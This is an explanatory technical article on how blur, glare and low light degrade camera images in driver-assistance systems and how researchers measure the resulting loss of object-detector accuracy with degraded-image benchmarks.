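# Blur, glare and low light as causes of failure in camera-based driving perception

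## How blur, glare and low light reach an object detector

Camera-based perception is the part of a driver-assistance or self-driving system that finds vehicles, people, signs and lane markings in images from the car's cameras. Cameras are cheap, they record colour and fine detail, and road authorities design signs and markings for human eyes. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024) lists Tesla, BMW and Mobileye among the companies that have built vision-based systems. The central component is usually an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class (car, pedestrian, traffic light) and a confidence score.

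An object detector has only the image's pixels to work from. Image degradation is any loss of quality that removes or distorts visual information about the scene. Three forms are common on the road. Blur spreads fine detail over neighbouring pixels. Glare is a loss of contrast, or a patch of saturated pixels, caused by strong light reaching the lens or sensor. Low light leaves the sensor with so few photons that random noise is comparable in strength to the signal.

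### From the road to the detector

Light from a pedestrian passes through the air, the windscreen and the lens to the image sensor, which converts it to electric charge and then to numbers. A processor turns the numbers into a picture, and cables and memory carry the picture to the detector. IEEE (2018), in a white paper from its working group on automotive image quality, calls this the imaging chain and accepts that it always loses some signal quality.

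*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) divides the camera into five parts: the lens, the body, the Bayer filter, the sensor and the image signal processor. The Bayer filter is a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, so each pixel measures only one colour. The image signal processor estimates each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, reduces noise, sharpens the image, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result.

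*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser division that begins outside the car. It assigns each degradation to one of four causal stages (environment, sensor and optics, image processing, transfer) and separately records what the degradation looks like. It also measures how strong each benchmark's severity levels actually are. Blur, glare and low light are spread over the stages roughly as follows.

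| Stage | Blur | Glare | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | fog softens distant outlines | sun, headlights, wet or snowy surfaces | few photons leave the scene |
| Sensor and optics | defocus, movement during the exposure, flaws of windscreen and lens | scattering in glass and camera body, saturated pixels | random noise in the photon count and the electronics |
| Image processing | noise reduction smooths away texture | brightening of dark areas strengthens stray reflections | amplification raises noise with the signal |
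| Transfer | none directly | none directly | none directly |

The transfer stage has its own failures, such as dropped frames, memory faults and damaged cables. These failures can leave a detector without a usable image, but they are unrelated to weather or light.

Becker and colleagues state that they assign mixed cases to a stage by convention. Glare needs such a convention because the sun is part of the environment, while the scattering happens in the optics. None of the 59 degradation functions they collect from earlier benchmarks is named glare or flare, so anyone who tests a detector only with those functions will learn about its response to blur and noise but little about its response to sun glare.

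The windscreen, which many discussions of the camera leave out, also affects the image. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) demonstrates, mathematically and by experiment, that engineers cannot judge the windscreen and lens separately because they form a single optical system. It also concludes that nobody yet knows what optical quality the algorithms need. Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025), in *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, traced rays through the windscreen and camera of a General Motors car and found that single points of light arrived as blobs, shifted sideways by refraction in the glass. The windscreen's effect matters most when a developer collects training images with a camera on the roof and then runs the network behind the glass, a problem that *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on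 optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) singles out. Its experiments indicate that windscreen flaws can significantly worsen a network's performance.

### Three blurs that look alike

Defocus, movement and noise reduction can all blur an image. The blur from each differs in what makes it worse, where in the image it appears and how long it lasts.

A real lens spreads each point of the scene into a small patch, whose shape is called the point spread function, and the image is the sum of these overlapping patches. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, point out that the patch changes from the centre of the image to its edge and differs between colours, so the uniform disc that many benchmarks use to simulate defocus is a poor approximation. Car cameras typically have a fixed focus, and everything beyond several metres is blurred by the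 same number of pixels. This harms distant objects most because they cover so few pixels. Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, name ageing and changing temperature as causes of defocus. Such defocus can affect every frame for as long as the cause lasts, regardless of lighting or the car's motion.

Motion blur comes and goes. The sensor collects light for some milliseconds, and whatever crosses the view in that time leaves a streak. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives a formula for it, which for sideways movement reduces to

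streak in pixels = focal length in pixels × sideways speed × exposure time ÷ distance.

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a relative sideways speed of 10 m/s, an exposure of 10 ms and a distance of 20 m, motion blur produces a streak 10 pixels long. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers about 50 pixels at that distance, so the streak is a fifth of the pedestrian's width. This fraction equals the 10 cm moved during the exposure divided by the width of the object. It does not depend on focal length or distance from the camera, so a lens with more magnification does not reduce it.

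Pedestrians walk much more slowly than 10 m/s, so most of the movement in the image comes from the car. When the car turns at half a radian per second, or a right angle in about three seconds, the same camera and 10 ms exposure give a streak of 10 pixels near the image centre for objects at every distance. Driving straight ahead causes less blur, and none at the centre. At 20 m/s the car covers 20 cm in 10 ms, or 1% of the distance to an object 20 m ahead, so an image point 500 pixels from the centre moves by about 5 pixels.

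A ten-pixel blur is a hard but realistic case. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) measured how fast about 52,000 labelled objects moved across the image of a car-mounted camera. The median was 4.5 pixels per 33 ms, and 6.8% of objects exceeded 20 pixels. Over a 10 ms exposure, those speeds would produce streaks of about 1.4 and 6 pixels. The streaks would span more pixels on a higher-resolution camera with the same field of view.

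Motion blur also has a direction, unlike defocus blur. Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, describe how it removes more fine detail along the direction of movement than across it. When the movement is sideways, a pedestrian's vertical edges blur away while the line of the shoulders remains visible. The blur also spreads the object beyond its bounding box in the sharp image, so the correct box becomes ambiguous.

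An image signal processor that averages neighbouring pixels to hide noise also removes real texture, often evenly over the whole frame. The IEEE white paper warns that noise reduction may lower resolution. Blur from this processing does not depend on distance or speed, and it tends to be strongest in the dark, where there is most noise to hide. Becker and colleagues conclude that a detector that handles one benchmark's "Gaussian blur" may still fail on defocus or motion blur that looks much the same.

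Visual appeal is a poor guide to how this stage should work. In *Learning Degradation-Independent Representations for Camera ISP Pipelines* (2023), an expert-tuned processor produced more attractive pictures than a learned method, but the detector performed better with the learned method.

### Glare adds light everywhere

Alam and colleagues explain that a point of light in focus should ideally brighten one pixel, but in practice light scatters and reflects inside the lens and camera body and reaches other pixels too. They describe the result as a sharp spike with a faint, wide skirt around it. The skirt reaches so far that a headlight in one corner of the image can add light to the opposite corner. They say cars suffer badly because cost and size push makers toward simple lenses without anti-glare coatings. Lenses whose imperfect surfaces and coatings scatter light tend to blur the image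 too, and *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats glare and blur as one compound problem.

Glare reduces the contrast between an object and its background by adding light to both. A common measure of contrast divides the difference between the two luminances by their sum. An object with a luminance of 100 against a background of 50 has a contrast of 50/150, or 0.33. If glare adds 400 to both, the difference is still 50, but the sum rises to 950 and the contrast falls to 0.05.

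Software can subtract the 400 that glare adds to each pixel, and the picture will look better, but the noise from the added light remains. If the pixel values are photon counts, the random error in the difference between two pixels is the square root of the sum of their recorded values. For two pixels that would read 50 and 100 without glare, the error is about 12 without it and about 31 with it. The difference of 50 therefore falls from four times the error to 1.6 times, even after subtraction. If the sensor saturates at 450, both pixels read 450 and the object disappears from the image.

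*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), a work on spacecraft cameras, distinguishes flares, which are distinct shapes that start from the light source, from glare, which spreads diffusely. Both can cover objects and lower the contrast of the scene. In *Robust Glare Detection*, Esfahani and Wang (2021) characterise glare regions by high intensity, weak colour and low contrast, and add that their appearance depends on shutter speed and exposure. Two cameras facing the same sunset may therefore record different glare.

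### Low light and the limits of amplification

Photons arrive at random. A pixel that receives N of them on average will vary by about the square root of N from one exposure to the next. This is shot noise, and *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) notes that even a perfect sensor cannot avoid it. The electronics contribute a further error, read noise, whenever they measure the charge. Counting each registered photon as one electron, the signal-to-noise ratio is

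N ÷ √(N + read noise²).

With a read noise of 5 electrons, 10,000 photons give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, and noise is barely visible, while ten photons give a ratio of about 1.7. Below 25 photons, read noise is the larger part of the error, so a sensor with less read noise helps, but the improvement is limited. For ten photons, the ratio rises to 2.7 with a read noise of 2 electrons and to 3.2 with none. *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) puts the read noise of a high-end camera with small pixels above 2 electrons. The IEEE white paper lists the current that leaks through a sensor in darkness as a main source of noise at high temperature. This current doubles with about every 10 °C of warming.

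The photon count depends on the camera as well as the street, because a larger sensor or a longer exposure collects more photons. A night scene that one camera records cleanly can be nearly unreadable in another camera's image.

Amplifying the signal, which photographers call raising the gain or ISO, brightens a dark picture but captures no more light, and it amplifies the noise too. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the effect by training 80 small detectors on synthetic images of traffic lights and signs, with noise matched to different gains. Detection hardly suffered at gains up to 40 decibels, a hundredfold amplification, and fell only at 48. This is encouraging, but each network was tested on the same level of noise it had trained on. The researchers also measured their noise with the lens covered, which leaves out the shot noise of the scene.

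### Why a setting that suits the dark worsens motion blur

According to *DiffPhysCam* (2025), the three ways to brighten an image each have a drawback. A longer exposure increases motion blur, higher gain makes noise more visible, and a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus. Automotive cameras conventionally have a fixed aperture, so they can adjust only exposure time and gain.

If each pixel receives ten photons in 10 ms, the pedestrian from the motion example has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.7 and a streak of 10 pixels. Tripling the exposure to 30 ms raises the ratio to 4.0 but lengthens the streak to 30 pixels, on a body 50 pixels wide. Halving the original exposure to 5 ms shortens the streak to 5 pixels but lowers the ratio to 0.9, so the noise exceeds the signal. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026) treats balancing sharpness, noise, shadow detail and highlights as the main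 challenge of working with short exposures.

Even in daylight, LED lamps can keep a camera from using short exposures. Many of them pulse too fast for people to notice, and an exposure that falls between two pulses records a red traffic light as off. EEJournal reports that OmniVision's OX03C10, a sensor for cars, lengthens its exposure to 11 ms to catch such lights, which is one full cycle at 90 pulses per second. The 10 ms exposure in the examples is therefore ordinary. The sensor also takes several exposures, a common way to capture very bright and very dark areas in one picture. The IEEE white paper lists ghost edges on moving objects as a drawback of this technique, which appear because the exposures are taken one after another.

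### Fog, rain and dirt

Weather and dirt mostly act through the same three mechanisms. Fog scatters daylight toward the camera, adding light to the image much as glare does, which is why Alam and colleagues borrow from methods for removing haze. Unlike lens glare, fog has a stronger effect at greater distances and also weakens the light coming from the object, so distant vehicles fade first. Raindrops on the glass bend light, which blurs or distorts patches of the view, and at night they scatter light from headlights.

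Dirt blocks part of the view, and it can do more harm when the sun shines on it. The IEEE white paper shows two successive video frames from a car with a dirty windscreen as it drives into a tunnel. In the first, sunlit dust hides the car ahead almost completely. In the second, milliseconds later, the tunnel shades the windscreen and the car ahead is clearly visible, although neither the dirt nor that car has changed. Ceccarelli and Secci count dirt, ice, condensation and rain as lens failures, whereas the general scheme of Becker and colleagues puts dirt and droplets under the environment. The classification makes no difference to the detector, but it matters to an engineer choosing between a wiper and a better lens.

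### What a detector outputs, and how researchers score it

A detector produces a list of candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The driving system discards boxes that score below a threshold. Researchers evaluate the rest by comparing them with boxes that people, or a simulator, have drawn around the real objects. They measure the match between two boxes by intersection over union, which is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. A detection usually counts as correct if the class is right and this ratio exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5.

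Blur can shift or widen the box that a detector places around the pedestrian 50 pixels wide. If the box is the right size but 10 pixels to one side, it shares 40 pixels of width with the true box and the two together cover 60, a ratio of 0.67. That counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. A box that includes the whole 10-pixel blur streak is 60 pixels wide and scores 0.83.

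Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real objects. On a street with four pedestrians, for example, the detector might output five boxes for them but none that fits the fourth pedestrian.

| Box | Fits a pedestrian | Confidence, clear image | Confidence, degraded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | yes | 0.85 | 0.45 |
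| C | no | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| D | yes | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| E | no | 0.15 | 0.08 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the clear image keeps boxes A, B and C. Two of the three are correct, so precision is 0.67, and recall is two out of four, or 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds box D, which is correct, and raises both figures to 0.75. In other images, it would instead add more false boxes, and braking for objects that are not there is also dangerous.

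Mean average precision, or mAP, does not require choosing a score threshold. Researchers go down the list from the highest score and note the precision each time they reach another real object. Here that gives 1, 1 and 0.75, with 0 for the pedestrian missing from the list, for an average of 0.69. They repeat this for every class and average the results. The widely used COCO benchmark also averages over ten overlap limits from 0.5 to 0.95, so a badly placed box loses part of its credit.

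In the degraded image every score has dropped, but the order is the same, so average precision is still 0.69. At the threshold of 0.5, however, only box A remains. Recall has halved to 0.25, while precision has risen to 1. Real degradation usually changes the order too, so mAP does fall in most tests. But a loss that matters on the road may not show up in mAP scores, because mAP includes boxes that a vehicle would discard. Becker and colleagues, for instance, ran their detectors with a threshold of 0.001.

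### From a weak edge to a missing box

The early layers of a typical detector respond to local changes in brightness, and later layers combine these responses into shapes. A step of 50 grey levels from one pixel to the next is a strong edge, but blur that spreads it over 10 pixels leaves a slope of only 5 levels per pixel. Glare can reduce the same step when the camera compresses a wider range of brightness into the same number of grey levels, and noise can hide it among false edges. As the evidence for a pedestrian weakens, the detector's score tends to fall, and once it drops below the threshold, the detector no longer outputs the box.

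Detection rarely declines smoothly as image quality falls. *LOVON* (2025) compared the sharpness of each camera frame on a walking robot with a detector's confidence in the target. The relationship fluctuated strongly, and while the robot ran, the detector missed the target in many frames where the target was still in view. In *PaniCar* (2025), researchers filmed a parked car in the dark from five metres, with emergency lights flashing on its roof. A detector's confidence in the car also fluctuated, and the range widened as they slowed the shutter from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second.

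It takes less blur to hide a small object than a large one. In the General Motors camera that Bar-Shalom and colleagues modelled, a traffic sign more than 129 m away fits into a box of 23 by 23 pixels. That camera has a focal length of about 4,600 pixels, so turning at half a radian per second with a 10 ms exposure would leave a streak as wide as the sign. A gentle bend at a fifth of that rate would still smear the sign by a fifth of its width.

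## Tests that degrade clear images on purpose

To find out how much blur a detector tolerates, researchers usually take clear images in which people have already drawn the correct boxes, degrade copies of them with software, and run the detector on both versions. Most such software changes pixel values without moving any car or pedestrian, so the original boxes remain correct. The researchers repeat the test at increasing severity and record how far recall or mAP falls. One labelled dataset can supply hundreds of test sets this way without relabelling.

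### The 2019 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied the method to driving. They adapted ImageNet-C, a set of 15 degradation functions that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had written for image classification, to work on images of any size. Three functions add noise, four blur the image (defocus, movement, zoom and frosted glass), and four imitate weather (snow, frost, fog and overall brightening). The other four change the image's contrast, compress it, pixelate it or warp it. The researchers applied each function at five severities to test images from PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, and from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They asked users not to train on the functions, because the benchmark should measure how well a detector performs on degradation that was not in its training data.

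Two formulas condense the results. If P(c, s) is a detector's average precision under degradation c at severity s, its mean performance under corruption is

mPC = sum of P(c, s) over all c and s ÷ (15 × 5),

and its relative performance under corruption is

rPC = mPC ÷ P on the clear images.

The table gives the scores of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them.

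| Test images | Clear | Degraded (mPC) | Share kept (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

PASCAL's scoring accepts any box with an overlap of at least 0.5, while COCO and Cityscapes share a measure that also averages over stricter limits, so PASCAL's row is not quite comparable. The detector starts from almost the same score on COCO and Cityscapes, but on the degraded images it keeps half of that score on COCO's photographs and a third on Cityscapes' street scenes. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as an explanation, which is consistent with how little blur it takes to hide a distant traffic sign.

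They also compared detectors with different designs. A larger backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, raised the COCO score by 5.0 points on clear images and 5.2 on degraded ones. A more elaborate head, the part that turns features into boxes, raised the score by 4.1 points on clear images but only 1.9 on degraded ones. Apparently, better processing later in the network recovers little of an outline that the early layers have lost.

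The amount a degradation changed pixel values poorly predicted how much it harmed detection. On PASCAL images, Faster R-CNN tended to do slightly better under degradations that changed pixel values more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightening shift nearly every pixel but leave local structure intact, while impulse noise does drastic harm by replacing a few scattered pixels with extreme values.

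Seven of the 15 functions averaged in mPC add noise or blur, and none of the other eight imitates darkness or glare. A detector could therefore raise its mPC by handling compressed and pixelated images better without becoming any safer for driving at dusk.

### Failures of the camera

Ceccarelli and Secci examined how each part of a camera can fail. In an extended version of their 2020 study, they simulated the failures in 130 configurations. These include 25 strengths of blur, 10 each of brightness and noise, 6 of lost sharpness, 36 patterns of dirt, 16 of scratches and 12 of rain, ice or condensation. The rest are lens flare, dead pixels, dark stripes and faults in colour processing.

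The researchers ran six detectors on about 500 images from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car in and around Karlsruhe. They scored only the detection of cars, and a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 70% to count as correct. Four of the detectors use a single camera. The other two use a stereo pair, and for those two the researchers degraded the images from only one camera.

On clear images, the detectors' average precision was between 86% and 90%. Blurring the images by averaging each pixel over a 10-by-10 square reduced every detector to 60% or less, although a person can still pick out the cars. Lens flare at a random position reduced the least affected single-camera detector from 87% to 60% and the most affected from 89% to 57%. The stereo detectors lost at most 13 points to flare, probably because the second camera's image was still clear. Dead pixels (up to 500)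 and dark stripes lowered precision by at most 4 points.

Simulated raindrops on the lens lowered a single-camera detector's score by either almost nothing or more than half, depending on which of five raindrop pictures the researchers laid over the image. The name of a degradation is therefore a poor guide to its effect without the picture or setting used to produce it. Small differences in score also mean little. Three detectors scored up to 0.6 points higher with a little dirt on the lens than without it, and one stereo detector gained 2 points from a very slight blur. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute such gains to chance.

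### Noise, blur and brightness on the same detector

Lu (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Visual Object Detection Models of Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, gives the clearest numerical ranking on driving images. Lu trained YOLO 11x, a detector that outputs all its boxes in one pass, on KITTI, then varied the brightness, blur and noise of the test images separately, choosing each image's setting at random from a fixed range. The table gives recall.

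| Condition | Range of settings | All objects | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | none | 0.400 | 0.476 | 0.124 |
| Brightness | 0.3 to 2 times the original | 0.383 | 0.460 | 0.109 |
| Gaussian blur | window of 3 to 15 pixels | 0.273 | 0.332 | 0.080 |
| Motion blur | streak of 15 to 30 pixels | 0.112 | 0.149 | 0.009 |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of 5 to 20 grey levels | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.007 |

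Noise reduced recall by 91%, motion blur by 72%, Gaussian blur by 32% and altered brightness by 4%. Precision stayed between 0.70 and 0.76 in all five rows, so the main failure was missed objects, with few extra false boxes. The boxes that remained under noise had a mean confidence score of 0.71, against 0.77 on clear images, so monitoring only the mean score would hardly have revealed that most detections were gone.

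Recall is low even on clear images, mainly because Lu required an overlap of 0.8. The shifted box from the earlier example, which had an overlap of 0.67, would count as a miss. Some of the recall lost under blur may therefore come from badly placed boxes on objects the detector did find.

### Equal levels, unequal damage

Lu's ranking also depends on the ranges used. KITTI's images have a focal length of about 720 pixels, so by the formula for motion blur, a streak of 15 to 30 pixels in a 10 ms exposure requires the car to turn at 2 to 4 radians per second. That is at least four times as fast as a right-angle turn in three seconds, and a car turning that fast would rarely stay on the road. Longer exposures at night would bring such streaks closer to ordinary driving, but the setting is extreme for daytime motion blur.

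Adding too little blur can make a detector seem more robust than it is. *Robust Onion* (2026) tested detectors that find objects from a written description, and they looked robust to motion blur on all its datasets. The paper attributes this to the blur having hardly any effect on the images.

Becker and colleagues put numbers on this problem. They gathered 59 degradation functions: 19 in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from ARNIQA, a model that rates image quality, and 16 that imitate faults in real cameras. They applied each one at five severities to 5,000 COCO images, which makes about 1.5 million degraded images, and measured how far each result departs from its original. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

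PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ root-mean-square change in pixel value).

A lower decibel figure means a stronger change. A typical change of 25.5 grey levels gives 20 dB, and in these tables 50 dB means that the function left the image almost unchanged.

| Function | Software | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | ImageNet-C | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| Impulse noise | ImageNet-C | 20.0 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
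| Impulse noise | ARNIQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Defocus blur | ImageNet-C | 24.6 | 22.2 | 20.7 |
| Gaussian blur | ImageNet-C | 27.5 | 22.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur | ARNIQA | 50.0 | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| Motion blur | ImageNet-C | 23.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Motion blur | ARNIQA | 50.0 | 27.7 | 23.8 |
| Darkening | ARNIQA | 36.0 | 24.0 | 12.4 |

"Gaussian blur" at level 3 changes pixels by about 18 grey levels in one package and 11 in the other. ARNIQA's impulse noise had no measurable effect at any level in this test, so it would not lower any detector's score. In ImageNet-C, the weakest Gaussian noise is as strong as level 3 defocus blur, so comparing noise with blur level by level tests the noise at a greater strength.

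By the same measure, Lu's strongest noise, with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, corresponds to about 22 dB, the weakest level in ImageNet-C. An inflated scale may explain part of Lu's result for motion blur, but it does not explain the result for noise.

Other metrics rank the degradations differently from PSNR. SSIM, which compares patterns in small windows, rates ImageNet-C's motion blur at level 3 as a stronger change than its Gaussian noise (a loss of 0.038 against 0.027), while PSNR rates the noise as much stronger. SSIM also reverses PSNR's order for the two Gaussian blurs at level 3, with a loss of 0.015 for the ImageNet-C version and 0.081 for ARNIQA's. The blur alone hardly explains that reversal, but a difference in how the software calculated the metric might. Becker and colleagues present all these figures as descriptions of the image and warn against using them to predict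 how hard the image is for a detector. No scale for ranking the conditions is neutral, so researchers have to choose one and state their choice.

They then ran four detectors on the images, three YOLO models and the transformer-based RT-DETR. At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C functions generally lowered mAP more than ARNIQA's did, as expected of functions designed as stress tests. The simulated camera faults included abrupt failures that the other two groups do not reproduce well. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) also found larger losses from stress-test functions than from image-quality ones, and for most functions mAP fell steadily as severity rose. Some curves end too early, however, because a detector may hold up over all five levels and fail sharply just beyond the fifth, as Becker and colleagues note.

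### The lowest intensity at which a detector fails

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, search for the point at which a detector stops working, which tests at five fixed levels do not locate. They raise the intensity of an effect from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025 and compare the detector's output at each step with its output on the clear image. An image's first-failure coefficient is the first intensity at which the class changes or the box no longer overlaps the original box enough. The detector's score is the average of this coefficient over all images.

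Three invented images, with coarser steps of 0.2, show how it works.

| Image | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car close ahead | same | same | same | same | same | 1.0 |
| Car at middle distance | same | same | same | changed | changed | 0.8 |
| Distant pedestrian | changed | same | changed | changed | changed | 0.2 |

The car close ahead never fails and counts as 1.0. The average is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 3, or 0.67. The pedestrian's return at 0.4 makes no difference, because the search stops at the first failure. Pettersen and Zhu leave open whether real detectors recover in this way. If they never did, a much faster search would give the same answer.

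The real experiment used 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, and seven effects. The table leaves out shadow, rain and snow.

| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Sun flare | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fog | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Brightening | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Detectron2 is a software library whose standard detectors include Faster R-CNN, so the wide gap between the first and last columns may be due more to training or settings than to design.

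Pettersen and Zhu treat a fog intensity of 0.70 as the limit above which Faster R-CNN should be expected to fail. That is far too high for a safety limit. In the invented example, the detector already misses the pedestrian at an intensity of 0.6, below the average of 0.67. In the experiment, Faster R-CNN's failure points in fog had a standard deviation of 0.18, so it must have failed well before 0.70 on many images. A limit for use on the road would have to be based on the earliest failures. The measure is also lenient because it counts only the object that the detector recognises best, so a nearby lorry can keep an image's score high after the detector has lost every pedestrian.

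The intensity scale is also uneven. With simulated snow, the confidence of all four detectors fell sharply in the first 2.5% step, then rose again as the snow grew heavier. With rain, it dropped suddenly at about 40% and 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these changes to the software that generates the weather, because all the detectors reacted at the same points. They add that a usable threshold would need a physical unit, such as visibility in metres for fog.

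Simulated fog can be specified in a physical unit, the attenuation of light per metre. Michaelis and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, which uses this measure. The detector's score fell from 36.4 on clear images to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at attenuation rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. At the highest rate, about 14% of the light from an object 100 m away reaches the camera. An engineer can compare that figure with fog on a real road, but can't make the same comparison for a sun flare of "50%".

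Pettersen and Zhu's darkening test does not support their inference that the detectors can work at night, because it lowers pixel values without adding noise. Darkening looks almost harmless in their table, with confidence holding up until 90 or 95% darkness and collapsing only as the image approached black. At 90%, a step of 50 grey levels shrinks to 5 but stays clean, so a detector can still use it. In a real camera, cutting the light to a hundredth reduces 10,000 photons per pixel to 100, and the signal-to-noise ratio (with a read noise of 5 electrons) falls from about 100 to about 9. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) comes closer to night by adding Gaussian noise to its darkened Cityscapes images. If noise does anything like the harm that Lu measured, a darkness test without it misses most of the danger of low light.

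The results suggest a rough order of harm, although no experiment here measured blur, glare, darkness and noise on one scale. Noise did the most damage, followed by long motion blur. Moderate blur and lens flare come next, with similar effects in Ceccarelli and Secci's test, and darkening without noise comes last. The evidence is strongest for ranking noise first, since Lu found a large effect at a low measured strength, though with one detector on one dataset. Different settings could change the order of flare and blur.

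### A bright patch in place of the sun

Glare is the hardest of these conditions to simulate. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They imitated glare with a formula:

new value = old value + α × 255 × exp(−d² ÷ 2r²), with everything above 255 cut to 255.

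Here d is a pixel's distance from a centre that the software places at random. The radius r lies between 150 and 300 pixels, and the intensity α between 1.0 and 1.5. Since α is at least 1, the centre is always pure white. At α = 1, a pixel with an original value of 100 saturates if it lies within about r of the centre. In a 1,600 by 900 pixel image, a white disc of radius r covers 5% to 20% of the picture if it fits fully inside. At a distance of 3r from the centre, the patch adds only about 3 grey levels.

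Real glare differs from this in several ways:

- Its position is not random. The sun stands in the sky, often just above the road, where the vehicles and signals that matter most appear. Headlights sit at the height of oncoming cars.
- Stray light reaches much further. It can cross the whole image, whereas a Gaussian patch fades to nothing within a few radii.
- Reflections between lens elements add coloured spots in a line, as Ceccarelli and Secci describe for flare. The formula produces a single white blob.
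- The camera reacts. Automatic exposure darkens the rest of the frame when the sun comes into view, and an object in front of the sun turns into a silhouette. The formula brightens a finished picture, with no effect on exposure and no extra photon noise.

The patch resembles real glare most closely in the saturated area, where both destroy the image. A test with this formula therefore mainly measures the effect of covering part of the scene with a large white disc. It is a poor test of the wide, faint veil that lowers contrast everywhere else.

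With that reservation, the glare disc lowered the accuracy of four of the five models on questions about objects in street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, three others lost between 5 and 8 points, and the fifth gained a point. On questions from French driving theory tests, Qwen's accuracy went from 55.8% to 56.4%, perhaps because a model can answer many of them from knowledge of traffic rules, with little help from the picture.

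Mammen and colleagues also applied horizontal motion blur of 15 to 34 pixels, close to Lu's range. Qwen's score on the nuScenes questions fell by 0.6 points, while Lu's detector lost 72% of its recall. The two tests used different images, models and tasks. Blur that stops a detector from placing a box accurately may still leave enough of a lorry visible for a model to answer that there is one. Harm to a question-answering model is therefore weak evidence about harm to a detector, and vice versa.

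### Degraded driving video

Most of these tests use single images, though a car's camera delivers video. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides degraded driving clips. Aher filmed ten clips of about four seconds each from inside a car in Michigan, then made 600 degraded copies by applying 12 degradations at five severities. The degradations include motion blur, defocus, glare and sensor noise. Aher also treats low light, which comes with amplified noise, separately from underexposure, which only darkens the picture. Every degraded frame matches its original pixel for pixel in alignment.

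The dataset has no boxes around objects, so it cannot yet be used to rank the degradations by how much they harm detection. Each clip has a "health index" between 0 and 1. Aher calculates this index from the severity setting and a fixed weight for each of the 12 degradations, so it falls as severity rises for all of them, but it does not measure what a detector would miss.

Aher also tested whether a network could estimate the index from the frames alone. Its estimates followed underexposure and motion blur fairly well, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.73, but not defocus (0.12) or sensor noise (−0.16). The network also scored two of the undegraded night clips at 0.15 and 0.18, below the average of 0.28 for degraded clips. Aher attributes this to the network confusing natural low light with simulated degradation.

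A typical exposure for the night clips was 1/40 of a second (25 ms) at ISO 1600. That is long enough for visible motion blur in a turn, and the high gain makes noise visible. The "clean" night originals therefore already contain some of the degradation that the software adds, so severity 1 is a different test at night than at noon.

### What a single changed variable can prove

If software alters one thing in an image and the detector then misses a pedestrian it found before, the alteration caused the miss, because the street, the traffic and the pedestrian's distance are identical in both images. Two photographs from different nights would not allow this inference, since the scene changes along with the light. Lu similarly contrasts controlled tests with tests on real roads, where rain, speed and a dirty lens act together and nobody can say how much each contributed. Controlled tests also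 allow a fair comparison of two detectors, because both receive the same images.

The proof covers only one detector, one degradation function and one range of settings. It does not establish how often such images occur on the road or whether the function resembles the physical process. For instance, the simplest functions blur the whole frame evenly, but the motion blur from a car driving straight ahead is uneven.

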